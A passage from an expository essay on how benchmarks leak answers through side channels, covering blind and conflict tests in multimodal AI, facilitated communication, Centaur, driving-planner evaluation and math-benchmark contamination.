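Wang and colleagues then selected a final set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, from 4,432 candidates. Models scored 5.21% when given only the question and options, and 12.33% when given only the options. Guessing would give at least 20%.

Models would score about 20% if the text carried no information about the answer, so these low scores don't mean that the text has stopped giving anything away. To score 5%, a model must consistently favour wrong options. The researchers chose the questions partly for their difficulty and their dependence on the image, which favours questions whose text misleads models. Models that had no influence on the selection might score considerably higher.

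The scores with the image fit this explanation. Models scored 26.59% with the complete question and 28.47% with only the image and options, so adding the text did not help and may have hurt. GPT-5.6 Sol examined 300 wrong answers and judged that in 32 of them the text had overridden the evidence in the image, so misleading text is only one of the causes.

Choosing difficult questions also selects faulty ones, because good models will usually disagree with a wrong answer key, which makes the question look difficult. A medical panel classified 70 errors from the benchmark's development and attributed 29 to problems with the question or the data, more than to any other cause. The full score of 26.59% therefore doesn't cleanly measure how well the models read images, and Wang and colleagues describe the set as "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free".

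### Training a blind model on the test itself

A blind test of an existing model can miss patterns in the text that another model might learn to exploit. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that designers look for such patterns before releasing a benchmark. The deliberately provocative title refers to auditing the questions, not to companies training products on test answers.

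The designer divides the test questions into five equal parts. A language model trains on the text and answers of four parts, without images, and then answers the fifth. The designer repeats this for each part with a fresh copy of the model, so that every question is answered by a copy that did not train on it. If the copies score higher than the model did before this training, the test's text contains patterns that help predict the answers to other questions.

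The researchers used the language model Qwen2-7B. Its score on multiple-choice questions is the average probability it gives to the right option, and on numerical questions it gets partial credit for close answers.

| Benchmark | Blind, before training | Blind, after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (all questions) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| VSI-Bench (multiple choice) | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
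| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench asks about the layout and contents of rooms in videos, mostly with questions generated from templates. More than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". Dishwashers are all about the same size, so a model can estimate the size of one without seeing it. Some questions in CV-Bench, which was also built from templates, ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are one of the two objects in 64 of these questions, and they are the closer object in 60.

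MMStar's designers had filtered out questions that language models could answer blind. An ordinary blind test would not have revealed the difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench, because the untrained model scored close to 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. After training, it gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

MMMU, the college-level benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was developed, shows the opposite pattern. Training on the test's text barely changed the model's score when probabilities were averaged, though counting correct answers gave a gain of 5.4 points. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by relying on knowledge from its original training, which may include some of the questions. A designer therefore needs both tests, because testing a strong model without images can reveal what models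 already know, while training on the test's text can reveal what they could learn from its patterns.

A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test. Brown's team trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 without it, so most of the improvement did not require the video. A developer who looked only at the score with video could easily have mistaken the gain for progress in spatial reasoning.

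The researchers then deleted 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, using rules based on answer statistics, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The trained video model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they deleted the same number of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4. B-Clean has no such control. The rules also didn't use the video model's own blind answers, so they didn't directly target the questions it had guessed correctly.

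However, deleting questions can create new patterns, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat the training test on the smaller set. The size of some gains is also uncertain. On CV-Bench, the gain varied between about 13 and 18 points across runs. A small gain, like the one on MMMU, doesn't rule out patterns that a stronger model could learn.

### Answering from the image alone

Benchmark designers who focus on items that models can answer from the text alone may overlook items that models can answer without reading the question. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) tested 23 benchmarks for both. They replaced either the image or the question in each item with one from another item, kept the original answer options, and took the majority answer of three models.

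On MMBench, a general benchmark, models given the right image but the wrong question scored 41 points above the random baseline. On its Chinese version, they scored 80% with the right image and question, 70% with the wrong question and 34% with the wrong image. A newer model, Qwen3-VL 8B, scored 88% with both right and 75% with the wrong question.

One item shows two creatures and asks about their relationship, offering "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". If the question is replaced with one about the location of a giraffe, a model can still answer correctly by picking the option that fits the picture. It must recognise something in the image to do this, so the score is still evidence of vision, but it isn't evidence that the model can find what a question asks for.

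Madaan and colleagues found the same dependence on images in several benchmarks whose designers had tried to prevent answers from text alone, including MMMU-Pro and MMStar. They conclude that these efforts replaced one shortcut with another. Their evidence is indirect because they compared different benchmarks, not versions of one benchmark before and after revision. MMBench might have had the same weakness regardless of what its designers did to prevent text-only answers.

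Only four of the 23 benchmarks appeared to require both the image and the question when the researchers scored each benchmark as a whole, and the category scores revealed exceptions within those four. In one of them, COCO, models scored 54% on relative-location questions with the wrong image, compared with a random baseline of 32%. Another, POPE, asks whether particular objects are present, and each image comes with some questions answered yes and some answered no, so neither the image nor the question alone determines the answer. The three models together scored 90% on POPE with the correct pairs, and between 50% and 56% when either the image or the question came from another item.

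## Making the side channel point to a different answer

A *conflict test* leaves the item complete but makes the side channel and the intended channel point to different answers, so the system's answer shows which channel it followed. Pfungst did this when he asked Hans for one number and used his posture to cue another. When a tester instead removes an input and the score falls, the wrong answers usually reveal little about what caused them.

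Suppose the right option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, and a tester suspects a model of simply picking the longest option. The tester can write some items where the right option is longest, some where all the options have the same length, and some where a wrong option is longest. The length cue then points to the right answer, is absent, or points to a wrong answer. The table shows what to expect if the model uses the question to choose its answer, if it chooses by length, and if something about the test disrupts it.

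| Cue | Works from the question | Picks the longest option | Disrupted by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Right | Right | Often wrong |
| Absent | Right | Chance level | Often wrong |
| Conflicts | Right | Wrong, always the longest option | Often wrong, with no preference for the longest |

Only on the conflicting items can we predict which wrong answer a model relying on the cue will give. A model guessing at random among four options would pick the longest about a quarter of the time, and if it had to type its own word, it would almost never give the one the cue suggested. The agreeing items show whether the system can perform at all under test conditions.

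### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports a disabled client's hand or arm while the client points to letters on a keyboard. The method became popular in the 1990s, when people who could barely speak appeared to type fluent sentences. It mattered a great deal who was composing them. In one case, typed messages accused a father of sexual abuse, and he had to leave his home for six months during the investigation.

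In facilitated communication, the facilitator's knowledge is a side channel. If the client is the author, the words should depend on what the client sees and knows. In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested the 12 most competent users of the method at an institutional autism programme, working with nine facilitators who regularly helped them. The clients had to name pictures of familiar objects. In some trials only the client saw a picture. In others the client and the facilitator each saw a picture, either the same one or a different one.

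When the pictures differed, the only correct names the pairs typed were for the facilitator's picture. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website critical of the method, reports that none of 180 trials produced a clearly correct response to the client's picture. That count presumably excludes the trials with matching pictures, since pairs could name those correctly. The staff had expected the experiment to support the method.

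Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock reached the same conclusion in a 1995 study of seven clients and five facilitators, published in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. *Controlled Studies*, a list of experiments on the same critical website, describes their study and many others. In one experiment with 22 clients, at most 2 of 192 responses could have come from the client. In another, two of eight clients seemed to pass on some information the facilitator didn't have, though the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

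A critic of such experiments can always say that the method works for people who weren't tested. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, therefore tested all 11 pupils who used the method in the two schools in a Finnish city that practised it regularly. Based on the typed messages, school staff considered six of the pupils to be of normal or superior intelligence.

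For the reading task, the researchers gave the pupil and the facilitator separate pieces of paper, with the same words on some trials and different words on others. They also asked pupils to name objects while the facilitator's eyes were closed. Together these tasks cover all three conditions:

| Facilitator's information | Task | Pupil's word typed | Facilitator's word typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Reading, 28 trials | 18 (64%) | The same word |
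| Absent | Naming objects | 2% of trials | None to type |
| Conflicts | Reading, 72 trials | 2 (3%) | 35 (49%) |

The rest of the answers were mostly nonsense. Pairs correctly named 83% of the same familiar objects once the facilitator could see them, so the objects were not too hard to name. Across all tasks, pairs got 81 of 100 items right when the facilitator knew the answer and 3 of 190 when the facilitator did not. Even those three are doubtful. One was "pocketknife", which the same pair had typed just before, when the pupil was looking at a ball.

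In another task, the facilitator got a true but incomplete hint. The pupil saw a rabbit asleep in a cage, while the facilitator saw only the word "sleeps". Pairs typed "girl sleeps", "girl sleeps at home" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night", but none mentioned a rabbit or a cage. The facilitators had apparently filled in the rest of the scene themselves.

The facilitators were probably sincere. *Controlled Studies* summarises an experiment by Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow in which 19 people acted as facilitators for the researchers' accomplice, who could not hear the questions. The participants still typed correct answers to easy questions more often than expected by chance, and reported that the accomplice had strongly influenced the answers.

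### The objection that testing disrupts performance

Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, argue that experiments like these cause the failures they record, because autistic people may become anxious or overloaded in an unfamiliar setting and because having to give one exact word is unlike ordinary conversation. They count over 100 peer-reviewed articles in favour of facilitated communication and about 40 quantitative studies that did not support it. They also say that researchers who worked to reduce anxiety were more likely to confirm that the client was the author.

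Researchers had taken this seriously from the start. Wheeler's team let clients get used to the room, chose everyday objects and gave them breaks. Montee's team worked in natural settings with familiar pairs and ended a session if the client seemed anxious. Saloviita and colleagues went further by having the school's own speech therapist run the tests, mostly in her usual room, with the assistants whom the schools thought most successful as facilitators. She used no screens, and she accepted approximate words, such as "switchblade" for a pocketknife, in case pupils had trouble finding the exact one.

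The results are stronger evidence against the anxiety objection than the precautions are. Anxiety should also have harmed performance when the facilitator knew the answer, since the pupil was in the same room doing the same kind of task. It might explain blank or garbled replies, but not why a pupil looking at one word types a different word that only the facilitator has seen.

In the same study, some pupils also did better without help. One girl named all four pictures aloud and typed the words correctly on her own, but produced nonsense when a facilitator supported her hand. A boy who could write his name with a pen typed "gåujy" when his facilitator's eyes were closed. Most of the pupils were able to point, since eight of ten, working alone, pointed to every picture the therapist named.

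A defender might reply that anxious clients give up and let the facilitator steer. If so, a facilitator can write whole sentences without noticing, and someone would have to check the messages typed on calmer days too.

The disagreement persists partly because the two sides accept different kinds of evidence. Most of the supporting studies observe natural conversations, analyse the language of the messages or track the client's eyes, without controlling what the helper knows. Vikram Jaswal's 2020 eye-tracking study avoided such a control on the grounds that an unfamiliar setting could make participants anxious. The critic Katharine Beals, quoted by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, asked why the eye-tracking headgear would not do the same. The conflicting condition shows who is writing the messages, but an earlier study that defenders cite left it out so that clients would not have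 to "compete" with their facilitators, according to *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham’s 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?*, another article by critics.

### Centaur and the instruction to press J

A conflict test is harder to interpret when the claim being tested is unclear. In 2025 cognitive scientists presented Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They built it by further training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 experiments, which contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and its developers saw it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

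People's choices in these experiments follow patterns, such as repeating the previous choice, that a model can learn without using the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur still beat the specialised models when they removed the task but kept the history of choices. In other tasks, it did worse when they removed the history. They concluded that much of its advantage came from dependencies between successive choices.

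Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, added a conflict. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. In one of these, participants learn which kinds of tree grow well in two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and J to reject it. The transcript begins with the instructions and then describes each tree, the key the person pressed and the points that followed. The researchers altered it in three ways:

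- They removed the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time a certain pair of brackets appeared, whatever came before or after. Those brackets come before every choice in the transcript.

A model that followed the false instruction would always predict J and fit the human choices badly. But Centaur fitted the choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, both with the false instruction and with no instructions. Given only the choices, it still beat them on two tasks. Liu and Ding take this as evidence that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions.

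The researchers' own figures show that Centaur used more than those cues, because it did significantly better with the original transcript than with any of the altered ones, on every task. The false order also has no single right response. A model following instructions should output J, but Centaur was trained to predict a person, and the transcript shows that person pressing other keys after the supposed order to produce J. A good predictor should conclude that the order doesn't govern this person's behaviour. The researchers scored Centaur as though only obedience would show understanding.

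A fairer conflict test would change the task in a way that also changes what people do. The tester could run the experiment with real people who are told to plant the trees that grow worst. Centaur is claimed to predict human behavior, so it would be wrong if it still predicted the usual choices.

Whether the history of choices is a side channel also depends on that claim. People tend to repeat their choices, and a model meant only to forecast behaviour may use that tendency, but a model meant to simulate how people think about a task needs to use the task itself.

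Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, followed up both critiques on 27 experiments, where each critique had covered only four. They did not test Centaur itself. They trained smaller models on the same transcripts, and several of these matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. For eight models, they measured how much of the predictive performance survived each removal:

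R = (ln k − L_altered) / (ln k − L_full)

L is the model's average penalty, based on the probability it gives to the person's actual choice, and ln k is the penalty for spreading probability evenly over k options. R is therefore a chance-corrected share, equal to 1 when L is 0 and to 0 when L is ln k.

| Transcript | R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without the instructions | 0.84 |
| Task details also replaced by vague words | −0.12 |
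| Only the earlier choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions caused little loss, as Liu and Ding had found. Most of the total loss, 75.7%, came from replacing "a big white square" with "a shape" and the number of points with "some points". Xie and Zhu's result from choice history held on two tasks with strong sequential patterns, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

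These models clearly used what the participants had seen. But the scores below zero may understate how much can be predicted from past choices alone. With two options, an even guess has a loss of 0.69, while giving the person's actual choice a probability of only 10% has a loss of 2.30, so a few confident mistakes can push the average below chance. Transcripts full of "some points" were also unlike anything in the training data. Training models from the start on choices alone would give a better measure of how much those choices can predict.

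Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depends on the previous answer. The result is consistent with the models adapting to the structure of the task, although Oh and Gobet tested only one task of each kind.

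None of this shows that the models choose as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that other language models, given a description of a well-known learning task but no training on it, came close to Centaur's fit. Evidently, several quite different systems can produce the same predictions.

### The same options with a different question

In a multiple-choice test, a tester can create a conflict without inventing a false instruction by using a *contrast set*, which pairs items that look alike but have different right answers. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built one from pairs of questions with identical options. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block when they lower temperatures, and the other asks which option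 increases moisture. Any cue that favors "the sun" regardless of the question leads to the right answer on the first and the wrong answer on the second. A model that ignores the questions will therefore get half of the items right, however subtle the cues in the options.

Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so the researchers searched for them among 7,611 existing questions from six collections of commonsense and science questions. They linked two questions when the right answer to each meant nearly the same as a wrong option for the other. This made both answers likely to be plausible for both questions. A program then chose the largest possible set of links that used no question twice, leaving 820 questions. Three doctoral students compared 50 of these with randomly paired questions and found the wrong options in the linked questions significantly more plausible.

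Balepur and Rudinger tested whether the top models ranked highest because they could answer without the question. They ranked 12 models on the original questions and again on the contrast set, including the questions both times. A model that ranked high because of cues in the options should have dropped sharply in the second ranking.

None did. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.88 when the prompt contained five worked examples and 0.91 when it contained ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so, barring ties, only four pairs changed order with five examples and three with ten.

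This is good evidence about the ranking but weaker evidence about the scores. If all 12 models relied on the options to a similar extent, they would all lose points and their order would stay the same. The raw scores are also hard to compare, because the contrast set has two options per question and the originals had up to eight. A tester could estimate how often a model uses the question by counting the pairs in which it gets both items right. Random guessing would get both right in a quarter of the pairs, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same options would never get both right.

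### Altered proteins and wrong instructions

Similar tests have exposed shortcuts in chemistry and robotics. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a small molecule will sit in a protein, and they could do this from the chemistry of the binding site or by recalling similar complexes from training. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells, so that the two methods would give different answers. They replaced the amino acids at the binding site with glycine, which removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place, but all four programs they tested still put it there. When they used phenylalanine instead, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket, the predictions still favoured the original site.

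In robotics, a *policy* is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. If a scene in the training data always comes with the same task, the policy can learn to act on the scene and ignore the instruction. Policies that succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, fell to 0% in the harder conditions of *LIBERO-PRO* (2025). They kept making the same grasping movements when the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object or the instruction with gibberish.

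In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%, but rewording the instruction made little difference. Further tests showed that the policies tended to ignore the instruction altogether. A tester who saw only the steady score on reworded instructions might have concluded that the policies understood many ways of phrasing a request. Rewording a request doesn't change the right action, so only an instruction that calls for a different action can show whether a policy understands instructions or ignores them.

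### When the conflict spoils the item

Creating a conflict can make an item so strange that the result is weak evidence about normal use. A protein might not fold properly if every amino acid at its binding site is replaced, and the expected answer then rests on chemical reasoning about a molecule that may never exist. Contrast sets largely avoid this problem by recombining real questions and answers. Where that isn't possible, the tester can make an equally large change that leaves the two channels in agreement and check that the system still performs well.

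The conflict may also leave no single right answer, as with the order to output J. Suppose an X-ray shows cloudy lungs while the patient's notes describe a healthy person with no cough or fever. A doctor would weigh both, so a model that follows the notes has not necessarily taken a shortcut. The X-ray should determine the answer only if the claim is that the model detects pneumonia from the lungs alone.

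Finally, a system that follows the intended channel when the two channels conflict may still fall back on the side channel when it is unsure. A model that knows what aerosols do will choose "the sun" even if another option is longer, but may pick the longest option on a question it can't answer. Easy conflict items alone would miss this habit, so the tester also needs hard ones.

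## Changing the task so that the shortcut stops working

A planner for a self-driving car needs to know how fast the car is moving, so a tester can't fairly withhold the speed reading. But on a widely used test of such planners, the speed is nearly enough to predict the answer. This side channel comes from the way researchers chose the scenes and scored the paths, so closing it means rebuilding the task. Memorised test questions need a similar fix, because a tester can't easily remove them from a model but can ask different ones.

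### Matching a recorded driver

The test uses nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. A planner receives the recorded data from one moment and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. Its main score is the *path error*, the average distance between its path and the one the human driver took. A second score is the share of predicted paths that would hit another road user. Researchers call this an *open-loop* test because the planner never controls the car, so its mistakes don't change the data it receives next.

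The test is meant to measure planning from the car's surroundings. But a car travelling at 10 metres per second on a straight road will probably be about 30 metres further on in three seconds. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network that used no camera or laser scanner. It received only the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They called it an impractical toy, but its average path error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading planner that used cameras as well as the car's motion. The network's paths hit something 0.19% of the time and VAD's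 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases in 4,819.

The command also leaked a little of the answer, because it was "left" or "right" whenever the human driver moved more than two metres to that side within the next three seconds. Adding the command cut the network's path error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

Li and colleagues objected that the recent positions also came from a human's driving, so they removed those positions. They compared the resulting network with VAD and another well-known planner, UniAD. They also added a third score, the share of paths that cross the edge of the road.

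| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | Path error | Collisions | Road edge crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

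UniAD with cameras alone had a larger path error than a car that just keeps going as it was. The last column shows that both full planners stayed on the road more often than the small network, so the cameras were useful, but this could not be seen from the two usual scores.

The researchers also blanked out every image that the trained VAD received. Its object detection failed completely, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. They describe the harm to planning as minor. That is fair for path error but less so for collisions, which rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the path error jumped to 3.19 metres. This second result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because a competent planner given half the true speed would also plan too short a path.

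### Harder scenes and a different score

*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on a larger set of recorded drives, changed both the scenes and the score. It discarded scenes in which a simulated car that holds its speed and heading scored above 80%, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 80%. The simulated car's average score fell from 79% to 22%, while the human average rose from 91% to 95%.

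Both changes are partly a result of how the designers chose the scenes, which was by these two drivers' scores. A blind network that played no part in the selection is a better test of how much of the shortcut remains. It received only speed, acceleration and the command, and scored 65.6, while planners with cameras or other sensors scored about 84. The car's own motion was no longer enough to match them, but it was still enough to reach more than three-quarters of their score.

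The new score drops the comparison with the human's path. A simulator moves the car along the planned path for four seconds and calculates

score = N × D × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

N is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and D is 0 if it leaves the road, so either mistake makes the whole score 0. T measures whether the car keeps a safe time margin to other vehicles, P measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort. A planner that overtakes where the human waited loses no points if it does so safely. The designers also took the command from the road map instead of the human's path, which closed the leak that nuScenes had.

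By January 2026, one camera-based planner had scored 94.6 on this test, according to *Driving on Registers* (2026). Human drivers score 94.8. However, NAVSIM still evaluates only one plan per scene, and that plan always starts from a position that a human driver had reached.

### Letting the planner drive

In a *closed-loop* test, the planner controls a simulated car, so its actions affect what it sees next. *ReAL-AD* (2025) reports that the network of Zhai and colleagues completed none of the 220 short routes in Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the driving simulator CARLA. In *DriveE2E* (2025), Yu, Yang and colleagues tested the same network in simulated copies of 15 real intersections. It succeeded on 1% of runs, compared with 47% for UniAD.

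It also failed an open-loop test on those intersections, where its average path error was 8.36 metres, compared with about one metre for UniAD and VAD. So its success on nuScenes had depended on easy scenes as well as on open-loop scoring.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the same planners' published scores on open-loop and closed-loop tests. Path error was a weak predictor of closed-loop performance, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. The NAVSIM score was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. These samples are tiny, and seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between path error and driving performance. The NAVSIM and closed-loop rankings also differed in places. SafeDrive,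 a cautious planner, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalised slow driving.

Planners that score high on NAVSIM can also fail at basic driving. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six released planners on 269 turns in three simulators that recreate real streets from recordings. On NAVSIM's own turns, the four planners that had NAVSIM scores produced successful plans 86% to 95% of the time. In closed loop, the six planners passed 36% of the turns on average, and the best result by any planner in any simulator was 68%. A replay of the human's recorded drive passed 88% to 100%.

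Small heading errors explain many of the failures. When the researchers rotated a car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction, planners failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Which direction of rotation caused the failures depended on the planner. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns, while the same correction in a random direction fixed almost none. An open-loop test can't reveal this weakness, because the recorded human driver has already put the car back in line before each new plan.

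The simulated images might have caused the failures instead. The human replay can't rule this out because it follows a recorded path without using the images. The researchers' own planner is better evidence, because its pass rate on turns in one simulator rose from 19% to 76% after they trained it for turning, partly by letting it drive there. In the other two simulators, where it had not trained, its pass rate rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. The images evidently contained enough information for many more turns than the planner had first managed.

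### Closed-loop tests can leak too

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and on the controller, the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the controller in Bench2Drive was helping the planner, because it often steered toward the next point on the route instead of following the planner's steering. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of frames.

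They switched this off and repeated a ten-route version of the test. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A car that ignored its sensors, held a constant speed and steered towards the route points scored 48.57, close to both planners under the original rules. With only ten routes, the exact scores are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall as large as UniAD's.

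Zhai and colleagues' network scored 17.91 on Bench2Drive, so anyone who used it as the only blind baseline could have concluded that blind driving doesn't work there. The constant-speed car used a different side channel, the route points, and did far better. The benchmark's comfort score rewarded cars for standing still, and its correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97 across eight planners.

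### When more information makes a driver worse

Many driving systems learn by *imitation*, which means training a network to predict what an expert did from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. *Causal confusion* is this mistake of treating an effect of the expert's action, or something else that merely accompanies it, as its cause.

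The driver's previous action can mislead a network in the same way. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds and a camera records ten frames a second. In 29 of the 30 braking frames, the driver was already braking in the frame before. A network that copies the previous action gets those 29 right and misses only the first, when the driver starts to brake. When the network drives, the previous action is its own, so if it only copies that action, it never starts braking.

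The researchers tested this by adding the previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and video games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Networks that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions well, but they needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert moves better than networks without the number but still played worse.

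The same paper reproduces results from an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game. The study compared two networks that were identical except that only one received the car's past path.

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
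| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Anyone choosing between the two networks by an open-loop test would have picked the worse driver. The network with less information did better on all three measures of actual driving, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs.

Deleting the history also removes useful information, such as how fast other cars are moving. De Haan and colleagues instead used ablation, in effect, to repair the policy as well as to test it. They trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs by switching inputs off at random during training. They then let it act with different subsets and used the rewards to work out which inputs it should keep. Where an expert was available, they could ask what the expert would do in the situations where the network's actions differed most between subsets.

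Planners can fail in closed loop for reasons other than causal confusion. Whatever inputs a planner relies on, its small errors can add up until the car is in a situation unlike any in the training data. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds that a path can be close to the human's and still be hard for a real car to follow. A closed-loop failure therefore shows that the open-loop score overstated how well the planner drives, but finding the cause takes an experiment like de Haan's, which changes one input and keeps the rest the same.

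### New questions for a model that may remember the old ones

A tester can check whether a language model is recalling memorised answers by writing new questions of the same kind, altering the old ones, or using questions published after the model's training data ended.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k, a popular set of school word problems from 2021, with their scores on a new set called GSM1k. They hired people to write the 1,205 new problems without help from any language model. The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at nearly every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

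Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k's problems tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorised some of the problems. The relationship was moderate, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorising some answers had not stopped these models from learning arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

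In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. Changing the numbers affected models' scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range for the altered ones, which hints at contamination.

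The researchers also emphasized how widely scores varied between versions. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. They took such results as support for the view that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that chance alone produces a good deal of variation. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, whatever the numbers. On a test of 100 problems, the standard deviation of its score is

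√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Among 50 such tests, the best and worst will typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points. The expected gap is smaller if the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others, but gaps of 12 and 15 points are no sign of anything unusual.

The count of 21 models out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it looks. All of the models took the same 100 original problems, so if the original numbers were slightly easier, most models would do better on them. And the drops were negligible for some models, including GPT-4o.

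In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and scores fell by up to 65%. The drop showed a real weakness in the models of 2024, but the experiment doesn't test memorisation. Ignoring a distracting sentence is an additional skill, which a model could lack even if it had never seen GSM8k.

Later work used questions with a known publication date. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions soon after they took place, and found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, a well-known American competition. The best models nevertheless did well on harder competitions held after the models' release. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved long-open theorems. Nobody had written those proofs down before, so the systems can't have memorised them, and the broad conclusion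 of *GSM-Symbolic* no longer describes the best models.

A recent date doesn't guarantee a new problem, since competition questions often resemble older ones. It also doesn't help if the model can look up the answer during the test.

### Removing the options

The tests without questions showed that the options in a multiple-choice test can be a side channel. Chandak and colleagues remove the options with a method called *answer matching*. The tested model is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same as the correct one.

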